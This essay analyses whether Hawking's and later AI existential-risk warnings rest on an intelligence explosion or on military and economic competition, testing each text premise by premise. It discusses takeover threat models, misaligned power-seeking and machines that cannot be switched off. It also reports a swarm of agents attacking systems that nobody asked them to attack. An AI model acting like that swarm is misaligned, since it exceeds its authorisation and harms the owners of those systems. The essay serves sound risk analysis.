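# Does Hawking's case for AI as an existential risk depend on an intelligence explosion, or on military and economic competition?

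## The question, the terms and the test

AI existential risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) will wipe out humanity or leave it in a state from which it never recovers. The physicist Stephen Hawking was one of the best-known people to warn of it, and many computer scientists and philosophers have issued similar warnings since. Some of these warnings start from an AI that improves itself until nobody can match or stop it. Others start from rivalry between armies or companies, which gives each side a reason to give AI more control than is safe. A single warning can contain both arguments.

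In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that runaway self-improvement is improbable, because its defenders rely on growth rates that they have not adequately supported. If he is right, anyone who found Hawking's warning convincing has to decide whether to drop it.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, calls the runaway, or "intelligence explosion", the "foundational premise" of the existential-risk thesis, argues that nobody has ever observed one, and so rejects the thesis. Yet El Louadi also classes job losses and the concentration of power as risks already under way, and an argument from economic competition starts with those same risks. Thorstad concludes more narrowly that denying the explosion is a promising reply to the best-known argument for existential risk, made by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI-risk writer Eliezer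 Yudkowsky. Other authors have since tried to build arguments that don't depend on an explosion.

AI researchers still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is possible at all, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). So it is worth knowing what would follow if the sceptics are right.

### The terms

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers. A *catastrophe* is a vast disaster from which humanity may still recover. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that an event could kill billions of people without causing extinction, since people live all over the globe and some of them depend little on modern infrastructure. A society's failure to recover by a particular date also doesn't prove that it never will.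 They also describe a case without a disaster, in which people stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any real influence over the direction of civilisation. That outcome also meets the definition of existential. Anyone who warns of an existential risk therefore has to show that the harm would be permanent as well as severe.

Definitions of existential risk vary a little. Bostrom's covers all intelligent life that originates on Earth, while *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) covers only humanity, as does most of the public debate.

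*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, however it came about. The term covers AI that arrives through a sudden runaway as well as AI that takes fifty years of human engineering.

*Recursive self-improvement* is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses the term both for cases where humans still do almost all the work and for cases where AI does all of it. Recursive self-improvement in this broad sense might accelerate wildly, multiply the speed of progress by a fixed amount, or fizzle out after a few gains. Only the first is an *intelligence explosion*, in which progress keeps accelerating until AI is far beyond human level. Disproving an intelligence explosion would therefore not rule out a smaller speed-up in AI research, which could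 still matter a good deal. Ord worries that faster progress in AI capabilities would outrun safety research and society's ability to respond.

*Misaligned goals* are goals an AI pursues that differ from what its makers or humanity want. Definitions vary, and Thorstad (2026) compares several in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Some define misalignment by the goals themselves, others by unintended behaviour that comes from flawed objectives. On any of these definitions, misalignment comes in degrees. Thorstad imagines an AI that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea. Its goals are misaligned, but they are no cause for concern. Anyone who claims that misaligned AI is dangerous therefore has to argue that the mismatch will be large, and of a kind that makes the AI willing to disempower humanity to achieve its goals.

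### Good's argument and what it leaves out

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked beside Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War. The argument that Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, put forward has three steps:

1. Suppose someone builds an "ultraintelligent" machine, meaning one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity.
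2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can.
3. The better machines could do the same again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

As Ord notes, Good implies that the last step repeats, so that one system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at building systems than the one before. Good did not work out how large each gain would be or how soon the next would follow, and most of the later dispute is about these two questions.

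None of the three steps describes a threat. Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He wrote that the machine would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The danger arises if that condition fails, though people often omit it when they quote the passage. An argument for existential risk therefore has to add that the machine will not be docile. That is a claim about goals and control, which evidence on the speed of AI research cannot establish.

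Good later changed his mind. James Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* reports an unpublished biographical note from 1998 in which Good suspected that "survival" in that opening sentence should be "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, added that the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence is a "singularity" past which our models of the future fail, and that economic and military competition would defeat any attempt to forbid it. In his argument, as in Good's 1998 note, competition explains why nobody stops the dangerous machine from being built, and the machine then does the damage. In other arguments, competition does the damage directly.

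### Three routes to the same conclusion

In the *explosion route*, AI takes over the work of improving AI and improves faster and faster until it is far beyond human level. Its goals turn out to differ from ours, and by then nobody can stop it from pursuing them.

In the *military route*, rival armed states each put AI in charge of more and more military force, because each expects to lose if it waits for human judgement. The result is a war from which humanity never recovers.

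In the *economic route*, firms and governments that hand work and decisions to AI outcompete those that do not, so the handover continues even if nobody planned it. In the end, people lose their say over how society runs and have no practical way to get it back.

The *ordinary routes* are the military and economic ones, and neither assumes an intelligence explosion. They may not require misaligned goals either. Even if an AI does exactly what its owner asks, the request may be one that rivals have to answer in kind. In reply to the objection that existential risk requires superintelligence, Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a system can occupy a consequential position without outperforming people at everything, because wide deployment and heavy dependence may be enough. They add that this does not show that a moderately capable AI could produce an existential outcome. Someone who argues from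 the ordinary routes starts with fewer assumptions but still has to show that the outcome would be permanent.

### The removal test

We can use the *removal test*, which works on any argument, to find out whether a warning depends on an intelligence explosion. We remove that premise and check whether the conclusion still follows. If it does, the argument doesn't depend on the premise.

A householder might have four reasons for concluding that the water in the cellar will reach the fuse box by morning: the mains pipe has burst, the pipe was eighty years old, rain is coming through the wall, and the pump is broken.

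If we remove the premise that the pump is broken, the conclusion fails, because a working pump could be clearing the water as fast as it arrives. Removing the pipe's age changes nothing, since the age only explains why the pipe burst, and we already know that it did. Removing the burst pipe itself weakens the conclusion. There is still rain and no working pump, so the householder can expect a wet floor by the weekend, which is a reason to move the boxes but not to call the electrician at midnight.

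Warnings about AI can go any of these three ways. The Bostrom-Yudkowsky argument, as Thorstad reconstructs it, depends on superintelligence emerging so quickly that a single project gains control of the world before anyone can respond. Without an intelligence explosion, the claim that one project would gain control loses its support.

Thorstad sets out the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument premise by premise. Carlsmith holds that by 2070 it will be possible to build powerful AI agents and that there will be strong incentives to do so. He also holds that safe agents will be much harder to make than unsafe ones that look attractive, that some of the unsafe ones will seek power over people, and that this will grow into the permanent disempowerment of humanity. None of these premises includes an intelligence explosion. An explosion could produce such agents, but whether the conclusion follows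 does not depend on how they came to exist. Thorstad still rejects the argument, on the separate ground that nobody has shown that AI agents will seek power to a catastrophic degree.

The weaker form is probably the most common result and the easiest to miss. Thorstad lists three hurdles for arguments that give up the intelligence explosion. If powerful AI emerges slowly, rivals have time to compete with it and people have time to learn and react. If it is less overwhelmingly capable, someone has to explain how hacking, money and influence would end humanity, when they might cause only a decade of severe harm. And if the danger is further away, there is less reason to act on it now, with safety methods that may not suit later technology. These hurdles don't refute a warning, and one that only partly meets them may still support a weaker conclusion, such as catastrophe instead of extinction,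 or a timescale of decades instead of months.

People who argue about AI often overlook this result. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the chains of reasoning in debates over AI risk, records ten speakers who concluded from "no credible near-term path to superintelligence" that an existential catastrophe is not imminent or credible. It does follow that the catastrophe is not imminent, at least for dangers that need superintelligence, but not that it isn't credible, because a danger can be credible and forty years off.

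Deleting a premise for the test does not mean asserting its opposite. The householder who stops assuming that the pump is broken has not learned that it works. An argument can also fail while its conclusion remains true for some other reason. Sienicki and Sienicki apply this to AI, writing that blocking one pathway reduces the risk from that pathway, but that the alternatives need checking before anyone makes a claim about the total risk. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) cites several authors who similarly complain that readers mistake arguments about catastrophic AI risk for one long chain, when there are many separate paths, each with its own assumptions.

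### Sudden and gradual

Kasirzadeh draws a distinction that is easily confused with the one between explosion and competition. It separates two hypotheses about how an existential catastrophe from AI would unfold. On the *decisive* hypothesis, a superintelligence causes abrupt, large-scale events that kill everyone or cause a decline from which humanity cannot recover. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

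Kasirzadeh distinguishes the two hypotheses by where the harm comes from, how it spreads and how it develops over time. In the decisive hypothesis, the harm comes from a single superintelligence that could reach into every part of the world's infrastructure at once, and the catastrophe accelerates in one direction from the outset. In the accumulative hypothesis, many AI systems each do limited, local harm, which spreads selectively through particular clusters of institutions. This path can include partial recoveries, even as the whole system grows more fragile.

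This is useful, and it includes slow dangers that the older literature tended to leave out. But Kasirzadeh defines the decisive hypothesis by both the speed of the disaster and the kind of AI that causes it, and these can vary independently. (Kasirzadeh notes that the argument would also cover narrower AI with extreme capabilities.) A war can be sudden without superintelligence. Two nuclear-armed states might each rely on automated systems to detect an attack and recommend a response. Even if these systems had never improved themselves and were no more intelligent than a good staff officer, they would work much faster, and a false alarm could lead to an exchange of missiles within the hour.

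The military route can also combine a slow build-up with a sudden disaster. Kasirzadeh compares the accumulative hypothesis to the build-up of nuclear arsenals, where each new weapon raises the danger slightly. The build-up takes decades, but the war it makes more likely might last a day. The disaster that follows an intelligence explosion could also be gradual. A superintelligence could appear within months and then gain power over many years, as people gave it more and more responsibilities because it did each job well.

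So the danger could still be sudden without an intelligence explosion. Thorstad's point that slower progress gives people more time to react is a strong objection to the explosion route, but it is much less reassuring about war. Even if AI progresses slowly for decades, a commander will have no more time to decide whether an alarm is real.

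## Reading a warning for the route it uses

Few people who warn about AI say which route they have in mind. A reader can work it out by finding the worst outcome the author claims and tracing it back to the cause the author gives. The outcome and its cause may be several paragraphs apart, with other dangers in between, so a reader can easily attribute the outcome to the wrong cause. Hawking's texts are good practice for this. He returned to the subject many times between 2014 and his death in 2018, repeating some sentences word for word and changing others.

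### The 2014 article and its three periods

The earliest of these texts is an article in The Independent, *Stephen Hawking: 'Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence'*. Hawking wrote it in May 2014 with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, while a science-fiction film about AI was in cinemas. They write that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and that "it might also be the last" unless we learn how to avoid the risks. They then discuss the risks period by period.

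In the near term, they write, armies are considering weapons that can choose and eliminate targets, and the United Nations and Human Rights Watch have called for a treaty against them. In the medium term, AI may bring "both great wealth and great dislocation", a prediction they credit to *The Second Machine Age* by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee. Further ahead, they think an "explosive transition" is possible. They argue that no law of physics prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does, and that machines with superhuman intelligence could, as Good had argued, keep improving their own design. They imagine such machines outsmarting financial markets, manipulating human leaders and developing weapons that nobody can understand.

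The claim that AI might end human history belongs to the third period, the explosive transition. It comes directly before the sentence on autonomous weapons, so it is easy to connect the two. But the event that might be the last is "success in creating AI", and the authors must mean something that had not happened yet, because they have just played down self-driving cars and Siri as symptoms of a race that is still going on. They mention no consequence of autonomous weapons, not even a terrible war. AI becomes something that people may be unable to handle only in the third period. A little later, they compare our attitude to AI with shrugging at a message from a superior alien civilisation that will arrive in a few decades, which makes no sense as a comparison for a drone or a labour market. Readers who apply the warning to the weapons passage will wrongly conclude that Hawking predicted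 extinction by autonomous weapons.

The authors also write of an "IT arms race", by which they mean heavy investment in computing research, not a military contest. Competition here speeds up the technology, much as it did in Vinge's argument, but is not itself what harms us.

Hawking and his co-authors give reasons to think that superhuman machines are possible, but none to think that such machines would use their abilities against us. They never mention an AI's goals, so the reader has to supply that step. If we remove the explosive transition from their argument, physics still allows superhuman machines, which human engineers might build over many decades. We would still have to ask whether anyone could control them, but we would have more time to find an answer.

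In the article's best-known contrast, the short-term impact of AI depends on "who controls it" and the long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all". A drone that attacks whomever its operator picks is more dangerous if a dictator has it than if a cautious army does, so we can reduce the danger by changing who may own it or what the owner may do. If nobody can control a machine, it hardly matters who built it, and rules about ownership won't help. The useful work is then the technical research that has to be done before anyone switches the machine on.

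The contrast is helpful, but it misses the military and economic routes in their strongest form. Suppose two rival states each fully command their own automated defences, but neither controls how the two systems interact. Or suppose every firm in an industry could switch off its AI, but none does because the first to try would go bankrupt. In both cases it is clear who controls the AI, and the danger remains. Hawking and the others treat weapons and jobs as questions of who controls AI, so they never considered how competition might take control away from everybody. An author who wants an existential warning about war or the economy can't simply take one from this article.

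### The BBC interview

In December 2014, the BBC asked Hawking about his new speech system, which used a basic form of AI. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reports his answer that "full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". He expected such a machine to take off on its own and "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate", while humans, whose biological evolution is slow, "would be superseded".

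This warning depends more heavily on an intelligence explosion than any of Hawking's others. AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) gives a longer version of the quotation, which begins "Once humans develop artificial intelligence", so the take-off follows from the invention without any further condition. Without the self-redesign, only the comparison with biological evolution is left. Machines might still overtake us, because human engineers improve them far faster than evolution improves people, but they would not have taken off on their own.

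When Hawking said that humans "couldn't compete", he meant with machines, so the phrase isn't evidence for the economic route, which depends on competition between companies or states. Being "superseded" doesn't have to mean dying, either. Chess programs superseded the human champions years ago, and the champions are still playing. To explain how being superseded would lead to the end of the human race, Hawking would have had to say what the machines would do to us, and he didn't. The BBC's reporter added the lines about job losses and about the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who had called AI "our biggest existential threat", so they aren't part of Hawking's case.

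In the same report, Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, was more hopeful. He expected people to remain in charge of the technology "for a decently long time". He said we can't know whether a machine more intelligent than us would help us infinitely, ignore us or destroy us, but that he was betting on a good result. Hawking later took up both remarks.

### Ants, snails and machine owners

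In October 2015 Hawking answered questions from Reddit users, and Tegmark (2015) republished the answers in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. Hawking explained why a very capable machine might harm us, which filled the largest gap in the 2014 texts. He told a teacher who thought the media exaggerated the danger of evil machines, "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence". A superintelligent AI would be extremely good at achieving its goals, he said, and we would be in trouble if they weren't aligned with ours. He gave the example of someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill despite having nothing against ants.

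This argument needs a large gap in ability and a stronger party whose goals leave out the weaker one, but it does not need an intelligence explosion. People took thousands of years to get from irrigation ditches to hydroelectric dams, and that slow progress does not protect ants whose nest is flooded by a reservoir. Hawking did describe an explosion on Reddit, in a separate answer to someone who asked how a creature could become more intelligent than its creator. He replied that once AI is better than people at designing AI, it might end up further above us in intelligence than we are above snails. That would explain how the gap became so wide, but the danger to the weaker party does not depend on how the gap arose.

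The anthill comparison doesn't show that AI would cause extinction, though. Dams have drowned many anthills, and ants still live nearly everywhere. Anyone who argues for extinction has to add that the AI's projects would take up almost everything people need to live. Hawking partly supported this claim by citing the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's view that an extremely intelligent AI will probably develop a drive to survive and to acquire resources, since both help with whatever goal it has. But Hawking concluded only that this "can cause problems for humans whose resources get taken away".

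Hawking declined to say when any of this might happen and told readers not to trust anyone who claimed to be sure. He wanted research to start immediately because it might take decades to work out how to make AI beneficial, which is a reason to start early even if AI improves slowly.

Another user asked about technological unemployment. Hawking replied that if machines produce everything we need, everyone can live in luxury if the wealth is shared, or "most people can end up miserably poor" if the machines' owners successfully lobby against sharing it. He thought the trend so far was towards the second outcome. This economic argument is more complete than anything in the 2014 article, but it ends in poverty, with humanity surviving and the owners still in control of their machines. To turn it into the economic route, someone would have to show that the poor majority could never regain its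 political say, and voters can still defeat lobbying while their votes count. People who quote this answer as a prediction that automation will wipe us out are drawing a conclusion that Hawking didn't.

### From "last" to "worst"

Hawking's later speeches were more balanced. Opening a research centre in October 2016, he said that powerful AI would turn out to be either the greatest benefit people had ever known or the greatest disaster, and that "we do not yet know which", according to the transcript in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* (2016). A year later, at the Web Summit technology conference in Lisbon, he repeated Carpenter's thought almost word for word. The National's *Stephen Hawking: AI could be 'worst event in the history of our civilisation'* quotes him as saying that we cannot know whether AI will infinitely help us, sideline us or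 "conceivably" destroy us. Although Carpenter was explaining a bet on a good outcome and Hawking was giving a warning, both were admitting that they did not know what would happen, and neither remark gives a cause for the destruction.

The dangers Hawking named in Lisbon were all ordinary ones. Detrick (2017), in *Stephen Hawking Isn't Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty*, lists them as powerful autonomous weapons, "new ways for the few to oppress the many" and economic disruption. This is probably the closest Hawking came to blaming weapons and economics for the worst that AI could do. But he was now warning of the worst event in the history of our civilisation, whereas in 2014 he and his co-authors had written of the last event in human history. A civilisation can survive its worst event, so without some further reason to think recovery impossible, the Lisbon warning is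 of catastrophe rather than existential risk.

Detrick adds that the week before, Hawking had told *Wired* that AI would eventually replace humans entirely, once it could improve and replicate itself. So he again linked the more extreme outcome to self-improvement and the milder one to ordinary dangers.

### What the 2018 chapter adds on war

Hawking's last work on the subject was *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?* (Hawking, 2018), a chapter of *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, which was published in October 2018, seven months after he died. The chapter combines most of his earlier material. In his scenario, AI becomes better than humans at designing AI, an intelligence explosion follows, and we then need the machines' goals to match ours. He repeats his comparisons with ants and snails. He also feared that AI could develop "a will of its own" in conflict with ours.

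This is Hawking's fullest written version of the explosion route, but he still gives no argument that nobody could stop the machine. At the very end, he asks whether humans can't always pull the plug, and answers with a joke in which people ask a computer whether there is a God, and it says "There is now" and fuses the plug.

The chapter also describes a way to reach superhuman AI without an intelligence explosion. Hawking wrote that if computers keep doubling their speed and memory every eighteen months, they are likely to overtake human intelligence within a hundred years. Human engineers produced that trend without needing AI to do the research. Hawking assumed that faster hardware would bring intelligence with it, which is open to dispute. But if he was right, superhuman machines would still be likely by about 2118 without an explosion, and so would the ants' problem. Their arrival would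 no longer be sudden, though, which removes a good part of the reason to think that people couldn't react in time.

In 2014 the weapons passage was only half a sentence and a mention of the proposed treaty. It is now much longer and consists mostly of questions. Hawking asks what the likely end-point of an arms race is, and whether it is desirable for the human race. He asks whether we want cheap AI weapons to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", on sale to criminals and terrorists, and whether we should arm ever more advanced AI and turn over our defence to it when we may not be able to keep control of it. He also asks what a military version of the 2010 Flash Crash, the stock-market plunge he blamed on computerised trading, would look like.

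These questions describe different dangers. The one about Kalashnikovs concerns killers who buy cheap weapons on the black market, which could lead to a great many murders but hardly to a war that ends humanity. The one about handing over our defence relies on the explosion route, because the worry is that we will lose control of more and more advanced systems, and arming them would make matters worse. Only the Flash Crash question depends on neither superintelligence nor misaligned goals. Two sets of programs could each work as intended and still react to each other faster than any officer could step in.

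This passage is therefore the closest Hawking's writing comes to the military route. To make it an argument for existential risk, he would have had to show that states would entrust enough force to such systems, that the fighting would not end on its own, and that the survivors could not rebuild. He attempted none of this and went straight on to say that the best time to stop the arms race was now. His questions may well be enough to support that advice, since one can oppose a trade in cheap robot assassins without believing that it would end humanity. In *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens*, de Haldevang accurately summarised the passage as a call to prevent an arms race followed by a question about a crash.

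The wording also changed in two small ways between 2014 and 2018. In 2014 the superhuman machines of the far future were "developing weapons we cannot even understand". In 2018 they were "potentially subduing us with weapons we cannot even understand". The 2018 sentence is the only one in which Hawking connected weapons with the defeat of humanity, and the weapons belong to a superintelligence, not to rival armies, so quoting it as a warning about an arms race attributes the danger to the wrong route. The medium-term prediction changed from wealth and dislocation to "great prosperity and equality", so by 2018 the economic part of the sequence was no longer a warning.

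### Open letters and short statements

Hawking and Russell both signed a letter that dealt only with weapons. Researchers presented it at an AI conference in Buenos Aires in July 2015, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, hosted the letter. The copy from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2015) lists 20,171 signatures, 2,981 of them from researchers in AI and robotics. The signatories objected to weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, which they thought would be feasible within years. These would include armed quadcopters that hunt for people of a certain description, but not remotely piloted drones, according to the reprint in EDGE3 Technologies' *EDGE3 Signs Open Letter from AI and Robotics Researchers* (2015).

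The signatories called a military AI arms race "a bad idea" and asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. According to Madan's *Scientists warn of impending robot wars*, they feared war, terrorism and global instability. They called such weapons the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", a phrase Hawking reused in 2018. So two of the people who wrote the 2014 article, with its talk of a last event in human history, endorsed an argument against autonomous weapons a year later that could hold without such an event.

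Russell (2015) answered the question about the end-point of an arms race in *What if*, three years before it appeared in Hawking's book. Russell argues that if the United States keeps its freedom to develop autonomous weapons, every other nation will develop them too, and that a treaty is the only known way to prevent this. The weapons would then get smaller and cheaper, until a vehicle could deliver millions of insect-sized robots, each able to kill one person with a tiny explosive charge. Russell compares their lethality to that of nuclear weapons and expects humans to be "utterly defenceless" against them.

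Russell gives the steps that Hawking left out, and they lead to mass killing by terrorists and to dictators who can threaten anyone with immediate death. But somebody chooses to launch the robots, and Russell doesn't argue that the robots would kill everyone or that no society could recover. The worst outcome is therefore a catastrophe short of an existential one, unless someone adds a reason to think that a dictatorship armed with such robots would last forever.

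The best-known warning since Hawking's death is a 22-word statement, quoted in full in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Its signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the company heads Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They don't say how AI might cause extinction. They mention nuclear war only as another risk of comparable importance, not as the way AI might kill us.

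The vagueness was deliberate. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reports that the organisers wrote in a preamble that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a short statement might help. In *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*, Bova (2023) reports that Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told journalists of "numerous pathways" to large-scale harm, including AI-designed bioweapons. One signatory may have been thinking of an intelligence explosion and another of a plague. We can't apply the removal test because the statement has no premise to remove. The signatures are evidence that well-informed people were worried, but they aren't evidence for any particular route, and disproving the intelligence explosion wouldn't refute the statement.

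In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another short statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and controllable. The preamble mentions concerns ranging from human economic obsolescence and loss of freedom to national security and possible extinction. The signatories are more specific than those of 2023 because they name the technology they want to stop, but they don't say how it would arise or lead to any of these harms. Their demand would make just as much sense if human engineers were going to build superintelligence slowly, though many readers will assume the word implies an intelligence explosion.

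### A bill, a shorter bill and an essay

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress with a similar aim. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), gives two definitions of the AI they want to ban. One covers AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which is a lower bar than the usual meaning of superintelligence. The other covers AI capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity". Anyone who builds such AI could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Sanders called AI an existential threat, citing scientists. In an interview reported by Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, he asked whether we really want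 a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control". This matches the long-term half of Hawking's contrast, again with no explanation of how a machine would reach that point.

Recursive self-improvement is in the bill, but it is secondary. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) explains that, besides superintelligence itself, the sponsors would ban any system with one of six traits that "could lead to" it. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is hacking into computers by getting around restrictions. Without the trait about AI research, the bill would still prohibit superintelligence, so the case for the bill doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion.

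The case for Casar's narrower proposal, by contrast, depends entirely on the premise that recursive self-improvement is dangerous. In November 2026 he posted "Ban RSI", using the common abbreviation, and told a podcast that a "skinny bill" against it would be an important priority for the new Congress. Recursive self-improvement could be dangerous without leading to a full intelligence explosion, since even with a modest speed-up, AI might improve faster than people can make it safe. Reason, which opposes both proposals, points out that the sponsors describe today's models as able to automate research to build smarter AI. On that description, they would be banning something that already exists, and neither bill helps a reader judge whether it will lead to an intelligence explosion.

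Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is more careful about this distinction. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". In the details quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Amodei describes a spectrum. At one end, companies use AI to write code for chores such as filtering data, as they have for years. At the other, a model builds its successor, which builds the next, "without any human intervention and understanding". He thinks AI may soon be capable of this and that no company should do it. He would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve future ones.

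This comes close to the explosion route, but the removal test shows a difference. Suppose each model took as long to build its successor as its predecessor had taken to build it, so that progress never accelerated. People would still end up with machines that nobody had supervised or understood, and Amodei's objection would still apply. His warning therefore depends on recursive self-improvement but not on an intelligence explosion. Lifland, by contrast, assumes that an explosion is coming and complains that the waiting period would not slow it nearly enough. Lifland's model suggests that the waiting period would delay AI able to match the best human researchers by only about two months.

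Two months earlier, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave a more concrete picture. It describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked machines and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. As with the ants, the danger comes from capability and misaligned goals. Without accelerating research, the same swarm would arrive later. Damage on that scale would be a catastrophe at most, although Amodei expects the damage to grow as AI becomes more powerful.

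Both essays discuss competition throughout. Amodei writes that commercial pressure towards a "race to the bottom" is very real, and that stopping altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this delay very substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei uses rivalry mainly to explain why developers move too fast to be careful. The harm then comes from an AI that escapes control or from people who misuse it, for example for cyberattacks or biological weapons, so his discussion of competition does not by itself place his warning under the economic or military route.

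### The warnings side by side

Where one text contains separate warnings with different outcomes, each has its own row.

| Text | Route | Worst outcome claimed | Is an argument given? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Independent, May 2014 | Explosion; weapons and jobs are separate, earlier problems | The last event in human history | Partly: why superhuman machines are possible, but not why they would harm us |
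| BBC interview, December 2014 | Explosion | The end of the human race | Partly: machines outpace evolution, but no step from "superseded" to extinction |
| Autonomous weapons letter, July 2015 (Stop Killer Robots) | Military, as far as an arms race | War, terrorism and instability | Yes, for a catastrophe; Russell gives the fuller version |
| Reddit answers on goals, October 2015 (Tegmark) | Superintelligence with misaligned goals; explosion optional | Humanity in the position of the ants | Yes, for serious harm; extinction needs a further step |
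| Reddit answer on wealth, October 2015 (Tegmark) | Economic, without permanent loss of control | Most people miserably poor | Yes, for poverty |
| Web Summit speech, November 2017 (Detrick) | Weapons, oppression and economic disruption | The worst event in our civilisation's history; "conceivably" destruction | No |
| *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, 2018, on self-improving AI | Explosion, with a slower path through faster hardware | Machines supersede or subdue us | Mostly: a joke stands in for the claim that nobody could stop them |
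| *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, 2018, on weapons | Military | None stated | No: four questions and a call to stop the arms race |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 (Center for AI Safety) | None given | Extinction | No |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Superintelligence, however it arises | Possible extinction, among other harms | No |
| Superintelligence bill, September 2026 (Sanders and Casar) | Superintelligence, with AI research as one of several ways there | Disempowerment of humanity | No: the sponsors appeal to scientists |
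| Casar's proposed ban on recursive self-improvement, November 2026 (Reason) | First half of the explosion route | None specific to the narrower ban | Hardly: people need better control first |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, November 2026 (Amodei) | Full recursive self-improvement, with competition as the reason for haste | Loss of control of AI; cyberattacks and biological weapons | Partly: people would no longer understand or supervise what AI builds |

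## Writing out the explosion argument premise by premise

Hawking described machines that improve themselves and machines that subdue us, but he left out most of the steps in between. The complete explosion route has six premises:

- E1: AI can do AI research without people.
- E2: Each improvement in AI speeds up the next.
- E3: The acceleration lasts until AI is far beyond us.
- E4: The AI that results has misaligned goals.
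- E5: Its capability turns into power over the world.
- E6: People cannot correct the error in time.

If all six premises are true, humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. The first three concern only how capable AI becomes, and they could all be true of Good's docile machine.

E1 requires more than AI that writes code for human researchers. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, accepts that some systems already improve parts of the machinery they learn with. But he thinks improving components under human direction is radically different from a process that sustains itself, and he expects people to keep supplying the new ideas behind major advances. If he is right, the pace of progress will still depend on human researchers, however good their tools become.

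E2 is about the time between one improvement and the next. Suppose an AI takes a year to build a successor twice as capable, the successor takes six months to do the same, and the one after that takes three. If the pattern continued, every later generation would arrive before the end of the second year. If each generation took a full year, AI would still double in capability every year, but E2 would be false. Thorstad calculates that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would still take twenty years to grow a thousandfold.

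Even if E2 is true for a while, E3 can fail. Thorstad compares the growth of the world's population, which sped up for much of the twentieth century. A famous model from 1960 projected that the population would become infinite by 2026, but growth slowed down instead. An intelligence explosion has to go very far. Thorstad quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who has in mind a machine at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

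### Could something so clever want something so stupid?

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. This *orthogonality thesis* is his answer to the many people who doubt E4 because they assume a superintelligence would know better than to destroy us for a silly goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve an end, which an agent can use whether its goal is to calculate the digits of pi or to cure disease. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for complicated goals, and an agent with an urgent desire to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

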